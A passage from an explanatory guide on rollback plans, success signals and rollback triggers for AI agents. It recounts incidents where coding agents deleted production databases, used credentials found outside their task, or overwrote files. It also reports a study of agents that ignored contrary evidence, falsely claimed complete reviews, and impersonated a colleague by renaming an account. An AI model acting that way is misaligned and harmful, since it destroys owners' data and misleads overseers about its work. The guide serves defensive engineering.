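| Server with 8 GB | db-4417, 8 GB | db-4417, raised to 16 GB by hand | Return it to 8 GB |
| Server with 8 GB | No entry | db-4417, 8 GB | Create another server |
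| No server | db-4417, 8 GB | db-4417, 8 GB | Delete the server |
| No server | No entry | db-4418, made by hand | Do nothing |

Engineers call a difference like the extra memory *drift*. If someone added the memory to keep the shop running during a sale, an agent that applies an unrelated change will also remove it. Applying the change will not affect the manually created server db-4418, but Terraform has no record of that server and cannot rebuild it if somebody deletes it.

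Terraform's "state" is therefore much narrower than the prior state in a recovery plan. Like the configuration, the state file contains no customer rows and no record of the e-mails the shop has sent. Putting back an old state file doesn't restore the servers either. It only changes which real objects the next command will affect.

Restoring the old configuration can destroy data. Some settings of a database server can't be changed after it is created, so Terraform deletes the server and creates an empty one with the new setting. Going back to the old setting can require the same replacement. Terraform's plan lists the replacement, but someone has to notice it before approving the plan.

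### The wrong state file at DataTalks.Club

In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course community DataTalks.Club, lost its production database in this way. He described the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata. Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. The agent advised keeping the two sites apart, but he put them into one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

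Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform stores the file locally by default, although an older version of HashiCorp's *State* recommends storing it in HashiCorp's cloud service, where a team can share it. With no state file on the new computer, Terraform planned to build everything from scratch. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, asked the agent why, and stopped the apply, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

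The agent then began deleting the duplicates one by one through Amazon's command-line tool. Meanwhile, Grigorev fetched the old Terraform folder, which included the state file, and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev didn't notice. It then proposed running `terraform destroy`, a command that deletes everything listed in the state file, because this would be cleaner than deleting objects one by one. That seemed logical to Grigorev, since Terraform had created the duplicates. But the state file now listed the production system, so the command deleted the database, the network and the servers behind the course platform.

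Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, because it left Terraform with no record of production and Terraform tried to build it again. The deletion required a second mistake, made when the agent swapped the files and Terraform's record then contained production. If the agent had run the same command before the swap, it would probably have removed only the duplicates.

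A recovery plan could have caught the swap. Terraform gives each state file an identifier and a serial number that rises with every change, and the plan can record both. If either has changed unexpectedly by the time the agent is about to act, it stops. A person reading a list of what the destroy command would delete would also have seen the production database. Grigorev's expertise alone wasn't enough to prevent the accident; he says in Rootly's interview about it, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that he teaches Terraform.

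Amazon's system made a snapshot of the database every night at two, but the deletion had removed the snapshots too. The event log showed that the latest snapshot had existed, but the link to it opened nothing. Around midnight Grigorev bought a faster support plan, which added about 10% to the monthly bill. Amazon's staff found a snapshot that customers could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table in the database had 1,943,200 rows of students' answers.

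Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage, stopped agents from running Terraform commands and set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night a program builds a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and counts the rows in one table. This shows that the backup can be restored and that this table is readable. Comparing the row counts of all the tables with those in production would be a stronger check.

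### Snapshots, logs, dumps and checkpoints

A *snapshot* preserves a whole disk or database as it was at one moment. If an agent deletes rows from a shop's database at 02:14, restoring only the 01:00 snapshot also discards the other changes made in the 74 minutes between.

*Point-in-time recovery* closes that gap. Database programs such as PostgreSQL write each change to a log before they write it to the tables. If the shop keeps a full copy and the log, it can restore the copy and replay the log up to 02:13. The shop has to switch this feature on beforehand, because it can't return to a moment earlier than the first full copy made after the feature is on.

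A *logical dump* is an export of the database's contents to a file, which can be loaded into another server or another company's cloud. Like a snapshot, it records the database at a single moment, but it is easier to store elsewhere.

Version control systems such as Git keep every committed version of a file. They suit program code and Terraform configurations, but they don't hold database rows or uncommitted edits. They also store faulty configurations along with good ones.

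Some agents also make their own copies. Hermes Agent, described in Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, can save a project's files before it edits them or runs certain destructive commands, such as deleting a file. The feature is off by default. The table compares it with Git and with the database backup options that Railway, a hosting company, describes in *Backups* and *Back Up and Restore Postgres*.

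| Copy | What it holds | How long it lasts | Where it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway volume backup | The whole disk at one moment | Daily copies 6 days, weekly ones about a month, monthly ones about three | Tied to the disk; wiping the disk deletes them |
| Railway point-in-time recovery | The database at any moment in the window | About four weeks | A separate storage area at Railway |
| Logical dump | One database at one moment | As long as the owner keeps the file | Anywhere |
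| Git | Committed files | As long as a copy of the repository survives | Each computer with a full copy |
| Hermes Agent checkpoint | Project files up to 10 MB each | At most 20 per project; by default, gone after 7 days without activity | The agent's computer |

The checkpoints make it easy to undo a bad edit. By default, a restore skips any file the user has changed since the agent last wrote to it, so it doesn't erase the user's later work. It also saves the current files first, so the user can reverse the restore.

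These checkpoints are a poor basis for a consequential action, though. The agent makes at most one checkpoint per folder in each turn of the conversation, so if it rewrites a file five times in a turn, the intermediate versions are lost. It skips folders with more than 50,000 files, and it makes no checkpoints when its commands run inside a container, an isolated environment that developers often use for safety. If a checkpoint fails, the agent goes ahead anyway, whereas Waghmare and Sufi require a call to be treated as irreversible until the software has confirmed the save. Only commands that affect files on the computer trigger a checkpoint, so `terraform destroy` and deletion requests to a cloud provider do not.

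### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. An AI agent wiped the company's database in nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Crane, posted the next day, gives the most detailed account of how it happened.

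The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the *staging environment*, a separate version of the system for testing changes, when it found a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's name for a disk. This required an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting disks. The agent sent a single request, and Railway deleted the production database without requiring confirmation.

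Crane wrote that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data, so the deletion erased them too. PocketOS restored the newest copy it could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. Firms that had joined PocketOS within those three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment service continued to bill them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover anything newer.

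On Sunday Crane announced that the data was back, and both sides later confirmed this to ABC News (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, agree that the restore took 30 minutes once Cooper was involved. It is less clear when those 30 minutes began, because Crane's Saturday post already quotes a reply from Cooper on X. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

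Railway's version, which its employee Abdelwahab gave in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from Crane's on several points.

| | Crane, the day after | Railway, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Customer backups | Deleted with the volume | "Unavailable" only in appearance |
| Other copies | None that PocketOS knew of | Off-site backups for disasters, made for every customer |
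| The token | Every token has full powers | Narrower tokens existed, but this one had the widest access |
| Time to undo a deletion | None | 48 hours in the web dashboard, none for the request the agent sent |
| Data recovered | A three-month-old copy | Everything |

Crane's post is out of date about the outcome. Railway concedes much of the complaint about the token, since Abdelwahab writes that the steps for creating one didn't make clear which kind to choose. The two sides disagree about backups partly because they had different information. Railway's staff knew of off-site copies, but Crane couldn't see them in the dashboard or restore them, and for more than a day he couldn't find out whether they existed. A recovery plan written on the morning of 24 April could not have relied on them.

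Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours however the request arrives, and delays the deletion of the backups as well. But its documentation still warns that *wiping* a volume, which empties the disk without removing it, deletes all its backups. In May 2026 a customer reported in Railway's forum that they had replaced a database volume by accident. The reply in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) said the 48-hour period applied only if the customer had deleted the old volume rather than wiped it. Before the PocketOS deletion, a customer had already asked in the same forum how to keep backups from being deleted with a wiped volume (tlonny, *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*).

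### When a copy is good enough

Even if a plan names a snapshot, the shop may have nothing to restore. Four conditions would rule out most of the failures above: the copy is complete, it is stored where the action cannot affect it, someone available can restore it, and someone has already rehearsed restoring it. These conditions draw on advice from different sources and on lessons from the accidents.

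A complete record of the prior state covers everything the action changes, including work people have built on the raw data. In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* because the finished edit had been lost and the backup had failed. TV4's investigation found human error and no AI involvement (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*), although the first reports had blamed an AI agent on the production company's server (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The raw footage survived, so the company can cut the series again, but the premiere has moved from November to 2027.

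A complete copy also has to match the records in other systems. PocketOS's old database was intact, but it lacked three months of customers that the payment service had. If the shop's agent changes both customer records and courier bookings, the plan needs copies of both from the same moment, or a way to reconcile them.

A good test of the second condition is whether any credentials that the agent holds, or could find, can delete the copy. At each of PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, a single request deleted both the database and the backups that the owner could see. The remedy is for backups to "live in a different blast radius", as Crane demands. For a single migration, this can be a separate account at the same provider with a login the agent never sees.

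Before an AI system changes a company's only copy of its customer data, a backup may need to be stored with a different cloud provider. *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (The Pragmatic Engineer, 2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets in 2024. Google's duplicates in other regions didn't prevent the loss, and the fund recovered because it had a backup with another company. In May 2026 Google Cloud blocked Railway's account, which took Railway offline. Copies on a blocked account may be undamaged, but nobody can use them until the provider lifts the block.

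Someone must also be able to carry out the restore when it is needed. Grigorev and Crane both got their data back from copies that only the provider's employees could reach. Grigorev had to pay for a faster response in the middle of the night, and Crane waited until Sunday. The handoff owner should have the permission and instructions to restore the copy without the provider's help. Where a copy can be restored also matters. Railway's volume backups can be restored only to the same project and environment, so they are no use if the agent has deleted the whole project.

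A 2017 incident at GitLab, which hosts program code, shows why the restore needs a rehearsal. Late in the evening on 31 January, an engineer trying to repair a secondary database server mistakenly deleted the data directory on the primary server. The engineer stopped the command within seconds, but only about 4.5 of 300 GB remained. GitLab's post-mortem describes several safeguards that were not working. The regular database dumps had failed because the dump program was too old for the database. The system had e-mailed warnings about the failures, but the receiving server rejected them because they lacked a valid signature. Staff had not switched on disk snapshots for the database servers because they assumed the other backups were enough.

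By luck, an engineer had taken a snapshot by hand about six hours earlier to load fresh data into the staging environment. GitLab restored the database from that snapshot, which took most of a day because the staging disks were slow. GitLab lost the database changes made since the snapshot, affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. Nobody had been responsible for testing the backups, and one attempt to restore a database dump would have shown that no dumps existed.

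A listed backup can also fail to restore. In *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, a post by mycal2 on Railway's forum, a customer repeatedly tried to restore a backup. Each time, the system created a disk, failed to connect it and later removed it. Railway's staff eventually recovered the data another way and explained that the normal restore could never have worked.

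Reading the documentation is no substitute for testing a restore. Railway's PostgreSQL guide says restoring a backup removes all newer ones, but its general page on backups says the newer ones stay on the old volume. A team that has to choose between two backups during an outage needs to know which page is right.

The same guide recommends loading a dump into a scratch database, comparing row counts with production and looking at a few recent rows in the important tables. It also recommends recording how long the restore took and how old the dump was. A recovery plan should include both figures, because they show how long the service could be down and how much recent work could be lost. An agent that takes thousands of small actions a day can't rehearse a restore before each one. A nightly rehearsal like Grigorev's can cover the routine actions, with fresh trials reserved for large migrations.

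The shop's plan includes a snapshot, a trial restore and a log of later changes, but it should also state where the snapshot is and who can delete it. A fuller entry would read: "The 01:00 snapshot of all 412,000 rows is in the backup account, which the agent's login cannot open. Tom Reid restored it to a spare server by 01:30; the restore took 14 minutes and the row counts matched."

### Knowing which system the agent is in

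GitLab's engineer deleted files on the wrong server. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what led to its action, but this one is consistent with the request the agent sent. In both cases, even a perfect description of the intended target would not have covered what was actually deleted.

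A deletion on 28 July 2026 involving Prisma, a tool that programmers use to manage the layout of a database, shows the problem most clearly. To plan a change, older versions of Prisma may need a *shadow database*, a disposable one in which the tool replays all earlier changes to work out what the current layout should be. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that Prisma wipes this database at the start of every run without asking. If someone enters the production database's address as the shadow database's address, preparing a change erases the real data.

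A coding agent running Claude Opus 5 caused Prisma to drop all 22 tables in the production database of a developer's personal project, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), which relies on the developer's own report. The agent had access to production and was repairing the database layout by itself. It ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command for comparing layouts, with the production address in the field for the shadow database.

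*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the tool then rebuilt the database layout from outdated change files. Those files didn't mention the tables for blog posts and access keys, so these two tables were not recreated, even empty. The site also lost users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

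Requiring the agent to record the prior state might not have helped here, because the agent was treating the target as disposable, and a plan for a disposable database could reasonably omit a copy. A gate based on the command's name might also have let it through, since "diff" suggests that it only compares. The agent therefore has to establish in the plan which system it is connected to before describing that system's condition. One query would have been enough to do this, because a scratch database shouldn't contain 22 tables of users and reviews.

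Madden, writing for Prisma, describes a check built into the tool's new version. Each database carries a marker showing which version of the layout it has, and each change file names the version it starts from. If the two don't match, Prisma does not run the change. The new version also has no shadow database, so the July mistake can't happen in it. But the marker won't stop a change sent to the wrong connection address if the test and production databases have the same layout version, as they often will, so Madden is wrong to list that error among those the marker always stops.

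A label stored inside the database, such as a row that reads "production", is unreliable because any copy made for testing contains it too. Grigorev's nightly restored database, for example, would also be labelled as production. The identifier that the hosting provider assigns is more dependable, because a restored copy gets a new one. The plan can record that identifier next to the snapshot, and the gate can compare it with the target's identifier immediately before the agent acts.

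## Deciding beforehand what counts as success

An agent can connect to the right database, complete every step of a migration and still leave an online shop unable to take orders. The plan therefore needs a measure of success that would give a different result if the migration had failed. The agent's own message that the migration is complete isn't enough, because the agent could send it in either case. A better measure tracks an effect on the people who use the system over a stated period and compares it with a baseline from before the migration. The measurement should also come from a source other than the agent.

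### Three checks on one change

A command can run without changing the system as intended, and a system in the intended state may still not work for customers. The shop needs to check separately whether the command ran, whether the system reached the intended state, and whether it works for customers, because each check misses some faults.

| Check | For the customer table | A fault it can miss |
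|---|---|---|
| The command returned without error | The migration program finishes and gives no error code | The program skipped addresses it could not split |
| The system reached the intended state | Every customer is in the new table, and the three new fields together match the old address | The checkout page still looks for the old field |
| Users get the service | Customers complete checkouts at the usual rate | Garbled addresses of customers who have not ordered since the change |

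The shop plans to check the table by comparing 1,000 random addresses, which is a weak test. If 300 of the 412,000 addresses were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be (1 − 300/412,000)^1,000, or about 48%. A program can compare every row instead. It should match individual customer numbers and not just the total number of rows, because people keep registering during the migration, and six new registrations would hide the loss of six old customers.

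In July 2025, Google's Gemini command-line agent moved a user's files into a folder it had failed to create, because it did not check whether the folder existed. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) recounts the analysis by the user, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta. He had asked the agent to rename its working folder and move the contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly noted that it could not rename a folder from inside it, and proposed creating the new folder and then moving the files.

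On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist renames the file instead. Each file therefore took the name intended for the folder and overwrote the previous file, until only the last was left. Gupta blamed the lack of a read-after-write check, which is an inspection of the system after a change to confirm that it took effect.

According to Vanlightly, the agent checked its work only by listing the original folder. It found no files and declared that stage complete. But the folder would also be empty after a successful move, so the listing could not distinguish success from the loss of nearly every file. Counting the files in the new folder would have revealed the problem, but only after the damage was done. To prevent the damage, the agent needed to check that the new folder existed before moving the first file. A plan with several steps needs a state check before each destructive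 step that relies on an earlier one.

### Measuring what users get

Site reliability engineers call a measurement of service quality a *service-level indicator*. Google's *Service Level Objectives* bases the choice of indicators partly on an understanding of what users want. O’Reilly's *The Reliability Stack* notes that engineers first defined the term broadly, as any careful measurement of some aspect of a service, and later more often as a ratio:

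indicator = good events / total events.

The shop's service-level objective, 99.9%, is a target for this ratio. A Google white paper gives one example of such a ratio, the share of requests that return a correct response within 500 milliseconds. Under that definition, a fast reply with the wrong address is not a good event.

The plan has to define what counts as an error before anyone compares error rates. The shop's plan gives a usual checkout error rate of 0.2%, which would miss the shop's 99.9% target every month. The two figures are compatible only if they use different definitions, for example if the plan's rate includes declined cards and the target leaves them out. An agent that switched from one definition to the other after the migration could make a bad result look normal.

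A monthly objective is also too coarse to judge a single change. If every checkout failed for half an hour on a quiet night, the shop might lose 40 orders, well within the 200 failures its monthly target allows. The plan should use the same indicator but compare it with a baseline, such as the rate at the same hour on the last few Sundays. Someone should also check the rate just before the agent starts. If the payment company is already having trouble at 01:55, nobody will be able to tell at 02:30 which failures the migration caused.

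Even with a good baseline, 40 checkouts are too few. One routine failure would put the error rate at 2.5%, above the plan's limit of 0.5%, but a fault that broke one checkout in fifty would have about a 45% chance of causing no failures in 40 attempts. The shop could watch for longer, or a program could place several hundred test orders through the real checkout page, using customers with awkward addresses. Test orders only cover the cases someone has thought of, so the shop should still watch real checkouts the next morning.

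Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes two outages in which health checks measured the wrong thing. On 30 September 2026, Microsoft was updating the gateways that connect customers' own networks to its cloud. Each gateway has a redundant partner, and the update was supposed to finish one before starting the other. The system marked restarted gateways as healthy before they had recovered their configuration and routes, so the update moved on to the partner and some customers lost both. After failing for about 30 minutes to fetch their configurations, the gateways switched to the last known good copies stored locally.

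A day earlier, a health check in Sweden had caused harm by failing too easily. It tested whether each server of a service behind Azure's AI products could connect to a database. When traffic rose to about 20 times its normal level, the servers ran out of network connections and failed the check, although the database was healthy. The system automatically restarted them, which left fewer servers to handle the load. The outage lasted almost six hours, and service began to recover when engineers removed the database connection from the check. An agent's recovery plan can have the same flaw. If the plan counts a dropped monitoring connection as a failed migration, the shop may roll back a change that was working.

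### How a faulty configuration became the last known good

A signal can measure the right thing but stop measuring too early. Azure Front Door is Microsoft's network for delivering websites. Its servers, in more than 210 locations, receive visitors' requests and pass them to customers' applications. On 29 October 2025 it failed worldwide, disrupting Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customers' websites. The outage lasted from 15:41 to 00:05 UTC the next day, according to *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025), a summary of Microsoft's findings by Cambrionix, one of the affected customers.

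Website owners often change their settings and expect each change to reach every site within five to ten minutes. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes how Microsoft's system rolled out each change in stages, starting with a small group of sites and moving to the next stage only if errors and delays stayed within strict limits. Once a change had reached all sites, the system saved the new configuration as the last known good copy.

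In the October outage, a series of valid customer changes passed through two versions of the control plane and produced configuration data incompatible with the servers' software. The servers loaded the data, began using it and signalled that the rollout could continue. After that, a background task cleared away the old configuration, and a hidden bug in that task crashed the main process on each server, which stopped the server from handling any traffic. By then the faulty configuration had passed every health check, reached every site and replaced the last known good copy.

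InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025) quotes Microsoft's early review as blaming a software defect that let deployments bypass safety validation, but Tiwari and colleagues later wrote that all the checks ran and passed. Their account is more convincing because it identifies the step at which the servers crashed. They do describe a bypass in a smaller outage on 9 October, when the protection system blocked a faulty configuration and engineers then got around it during a manual cleanup. Stricter enforcement would have helped on 9 October, but not on 29 October, when every check passed.

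Microsoft began deploying a "last known good" configuration at 17:40, two hours into the outage, according to InfoQ. This was presumably an earlier or corrected copy. Earlier copies evidently existed, since Microsoft later made it easier to return to any of them. The contaminated copy may explain part of the delay, but another defect caused the slowest part of the recovery. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that this defect discarded the configurations stored on each server, so the servers had to rebuild hundreds of thousands of them. This took about 4.5 hours, compared with about one hour if the stored copies had been available.

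Engineers call the observation period after a change its *bake time*. Before the outage, Microsoft released new versions of Azure Front Door's software over two to three weeks and gave daily updates to its security data more than 12 hours of bake time. Changes to customers' settings had only minutes of bake time because customers wanted them to take effect quickly. After the outage, Microsoft extended the rollout of these changes to about 45 minutes, then reduced it to about 20 minutes by March 2026.

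Microsoft could do so because it had also made the fault appear sooner. The servers now fully process a new configuration before they send the signal to continue, so a crash shows up within about ten seconds at each stage. Microsoft also added a process called Food Taster to every server. It handles no customer traffic and only loads each new configuration before the working processes do. In a drill in January 2026, engineers fed it a deliberately faulty configuration. It crashed, the system stopped the update within about five seconds, and customers noticed nothing. Such a drill tests the success signal itself, which few plans do. The shop could do the same by deleting 50 rows from a copy of the customer table and seeing whether its checks detect the loss.

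An observation period should last until the slowest effect that matters has had time to appear. For the shop, that effect is the 05:00 courier export. The plan holds the export until the success signal appears, so a fault that shows up only in the export would be discovered too late to affect the decision. The shop can solve this the way Microsoft did, by producing a trial export at 02:30 and checking it against the courier's format without sending it. Google's AI Operator also waits a set period after each repair, but waiting helps only if the effect can occur in that time.

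The success signal also determines when a new version may replace the old one as the last known good. Microsoft's system replaced its recovery copy once the new configuration had passed the rollout checks, before it had proved safe. The shop should keep the 01:00 snapshot and software version 3.14 until the real export has gone out and a normal day's trading has passed. If Sunday night's routine backup overwrites the snapshot, the new copy will include any errors the agent made.

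### Keeping the agent from judging its own work

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study from November 2026, gives reason to doubt that an agent is well placed to judge the result of its own task, even though it has usually seen more of the task than anyone else. The study examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions and partly on programming. A separate instance of Claude, Anthropic's model, annotated each run by reading its complete log and filling in 38 fields under a written protocol. It had to find the earliest fault that led to the failure, any evidence against it that appeared before the failure, and any response.

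| Finding | Runs |
|---|---|
| The log contained evidence against the error before the failure | 68 of 95 (72%) |
| Agents had that evidence and did not act on it | 60 of those 68 (88%) |
| An agent, tool or verifier flagged that something was off | 29 of 95 (31%) |
| A response fully removed the error | 0 of 95 |
| Restoring the agents' own state would have been enough | 35 of 95 |

In 41 of the 60 runs, no agent mentioned the evidence. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem returned.

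The collections contain only failed runs. If an agent had noticed the evidence and repaired the fault, the run would probably have succeeded and would not be in the sample. The 88% therefore overstates how often agents ignore evidence in general, and the zero is almost a consequence of studying only failures. No human repeated Claude's annotation, but for 88 of the runs the researchers could compare Claude's starting point for the error with a human label for the decisive mistake. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases, although they mark slightly different things. The tasks ran in isolated test environments and changed no shared systems, so the study provides no direct evidence about damaged databases.

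In one experiment that the paper cites, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs they claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. In another, researchers planted faults in the replies from agents' tools. The agents flagged 91% of explicit error messages but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible. A database that returns the wrong number of rows produces the second kind of fault. These results are a good reason to judge whether the migration worked by a fixed comparison, not by the agent's reading of the output.

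The gate can query the monitoring system directly and compare the result with the figure in the plan. The agent may read the same measurements while it works, but it should not have permission to change them, and its summary should not count as the signal. When success depends on meaning that no number captures, a second model can act as judge. The researchers estimated that an independent judge could have caught the error in 74% of the failed runs, provided it read evidence the working agents had not used. They did not rerun any task with such a judge, so this figure is not a measured success rate.

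The condition about other evidence is important. If M₁ and M₂ are the events that the first and the second check miss an error, the probability that both miss it is

Pr(M₁) × Pr(M₂ given M₁).

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same error 1% of the time. If both rely on the agent's log and the log is wrong, that rate can approach 10%, and the second check adds almost nothing. The paper cites a study of monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling them relied on a source of evidence they shared. For the shop, a row-by-row comparison and a set of test orders are a better pair of checks than two models reading the same transcript.

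The finding about restoring state concerns the agents' own memory and working files, but it also matters when restoring a customer database. In 56 of the 95 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so agents restored to an earlier point would have made the same mistake again. If the shop restores its table and the agent starts over with the same faulty program for splitting addresses, it will garble the same addresses. A rollback should therefore also suspend the agent's permission to try again until someone has approved a changed plan.

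### Fixing the terms of the task at the start

The same researchers judged that a *task contract* would have reached the error in 67% of the runs. This is a record, fixed before work begins, of the outcome wanted, what is outside the task, the evidence that will count, and the agent's limits and authority. The plan may change as the agent learns more, but the criteria for accepting the work stay the same. The paper writes a task as

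S = (G, I, A, B),

where G is the outcome, I the conditions that must hold throughout, A the set of authorised actions and B the budget. A run completes the task if G holds at the end. To comply with the contract as well, it must have used only actions in A and kept every condition in I.

The paper's running example, which is not one of the 95 runs, shows why checking only the outcome is not enough. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A check on G would have found no server at the end. A check on A could have stopped the agent at the renaming, since changing user accounts was not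 part of the task. Restoring the agent's memory afterwards would not have changed the account's name back.

The shop's plan already contains most of such a contract. G is the new table with every address intact, a working checkout is part of I, and B ends at 03:30. The plan doesn't list the authorised actions, so it should add that the agent may write only to the customer table.

A contract is useful only if it records the request correctly. In 10 of the 95 runs, the agent managing a team passed on a garbled or substituted version of the task, and the others worked on the wrong question. Writing that version into a contract would have preserved the mistake. The gate should therefore store the user's original request and check the contract against it.

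The agent may also discover that a criterion was wrong. Suppose the contract requires a postcode for every customer, and the agent finds 300 addresses that never had one. It should report this to the person who approved the plan and ask for an exception covering those 300. If it could lower the requirement itself, it could also let through a fault that erased thousands of valid postcodes.

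## Setting the conditions that trigger a rollback

The shop's plan has four rollback triggers: a missing row, too many checkout errors, a loss of monitoring data, and no success signal by 03:30. Writing the first two required guessing what kind of fault might occur. The 03:30 deadline requires only a description of success, so it also covers faults nobody thought of.

### Thresholds, deadlines and changes that expire

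A threshold consists of a measurement, a limit and a period. Short periods catch sudden faults, and long ones catch slow losses. A monthly error budget is a threshold with a long period. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* describes a freeze in which a team that has used up this budget may make only urgent security and bug fixes. An agent that makes thousands of small changes a day also needs a cumulative limit of this kind, because each change could cause two or three failures without reaching a limit measured over five minutes.

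The planner sets the deadline for starting a rollback by working backwards from the moment when it stops being useful. For the shop, this is the courier export at 05:00. If the rollback starts at 03:30 and is still unfinished after 40 minutes, Tom Reid takes over at 04:10, 50 minutes before the export. If it started at 04:30, he might not hear of the problem until 05:10, when the export would already be overdue.

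An engineer who changes a router's settings remotely can cut off their own connection and be unable to send the command that would undo the change. The network equipment maker Juniper describes a stricter kind of deadline for this situation in *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*. The engineer applies the change provisionally with the command `commit confirmed` and has ten minutes by default to confirm it. Without a confirmation, the router automatically returns to its previous configuration, which restores access if the change had blocked it.

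In *junos config commit question*, a thread on a mailing list for network operators, one engineer describes using the command with a five-minute limit and setting an egg timer for three minutes. When the timer beeps, the engineer presses Enter a few times to check whether the router still responds, then confirms the change. Without the timer, the engineer would forget to confirm, and the router would undo a good change.

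If an agent sends the confirmation as a routine last step, this arrangement protects only against a lost connection. Juniper's management platform, Junos Space, can send the provisional change, verify the configuration on the device, and confirm only if the verification succeeds. The shop's gate could likewise keep the new table only after the row comparison and the test orders have passed. Rolling back the router is easier, though, because its previous configuration is a small file and no customer records are added to it in the meantime.

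### Exposing a small share of traffic first

Google's *Canarying Releases* defines a canary as a change that engineers deploy to part of a service for a limited time and then evaluate. The rest of the service keeps the old version and serves as the control.

Suppose a new version fails on 20% of requests. If engineers release it everywhere, 20% of all requests fail until they roll it back. If they send it only 5% of the traffic, as a canary release, 1% of all requests fail. The fault is then hard to see in the overall error rate, so the trigger has to use the canary's own error rate.

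Unlike a baseline from earlier Sundays, the control also accounts for outside failures during the migration. If the shop's payment company has an outage, checkouts fail in both groups, and the difference between them stays small. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, guidance for an open-source deployment tool, recommends comparing the canary with a fresh baseline instead of the servers already in production. It also warns that one failing measurement can be masked by good ones in the same group. Operators can mark a measurement such as the error rate as critical, so that the canary fails at once if it is out of range.

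A canary for the shop could start with 5% of the customer table, or 20,600 rows. At 200,000 checkouts a month, those customers would complete about 330 a day, so collecting 600 checkouts would take almost two days. Meanwhile, the shop's software would have to read both layouts. Running the test at two in the morning limits the damage, but Google notes that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a migration that performs well at night may still be too slow for Monday's customers.

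Some actions can't be tested with a canary, which is a small trial before the full change. An agent that has to issue 1,000 refunds can issue ten and wait, but one that switches off the only payment system has nothing left running for comparison. Google Cloud's *Canary analysis* cites an older estimate by the navigation company Waze that canaries could prevent a quarter of its incidents. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, reports that CloudKitchens uses canaries for more than 80% of its service releases, partly because of the growing amount of AI-written code. This figure doesn't measure how much the canaries help.

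### How many failures should cause a rollback

Take a service that receives 10 requests a second. When healthy, it fails on 0.1% of them, and a faulty change raises this to 1%. In 60 seconds, 600 requests arrive, so one would expect 0.6 failures from a healthy service and 6 from a faulty one. The actual number varies by chance. If failures occur independently and at a constant average rate, the probability of exactly k failures follows the Poisson distribution,

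Pr(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!,

where λ is the expected number. Suppose the rule is to roll back at four or more failures. A healthy service sets off a false alarm with probability

1 − e^(−0.6) (1 + 0.6 + 0.18 + 0.036) ≈ 0.3%,

and a faulty one escapes with three failures or fewer with probability

e^(−6) (1 + 6 + 18 + 36) ≈ 15%.

Doubling the period and raising the limit by one gives a much better balance:

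| Rule | Expected failures, healthy | Expected failures, faulty | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 failures in 60 seconds | 0.6 | 6 | 0.3% | 15% |
| 5 failures in 120 seconds | 1.2 | 12 | 0.8% | 0.8% |

If the change is faulty, about six more requests fail during the second minute. That matters little for a web page but a lot when a failure means a payment sent to the wrong account. In a total failure, ten requests fail every second, so the count reaches five within half a second and either rule can trigger a rollback before its period ends.

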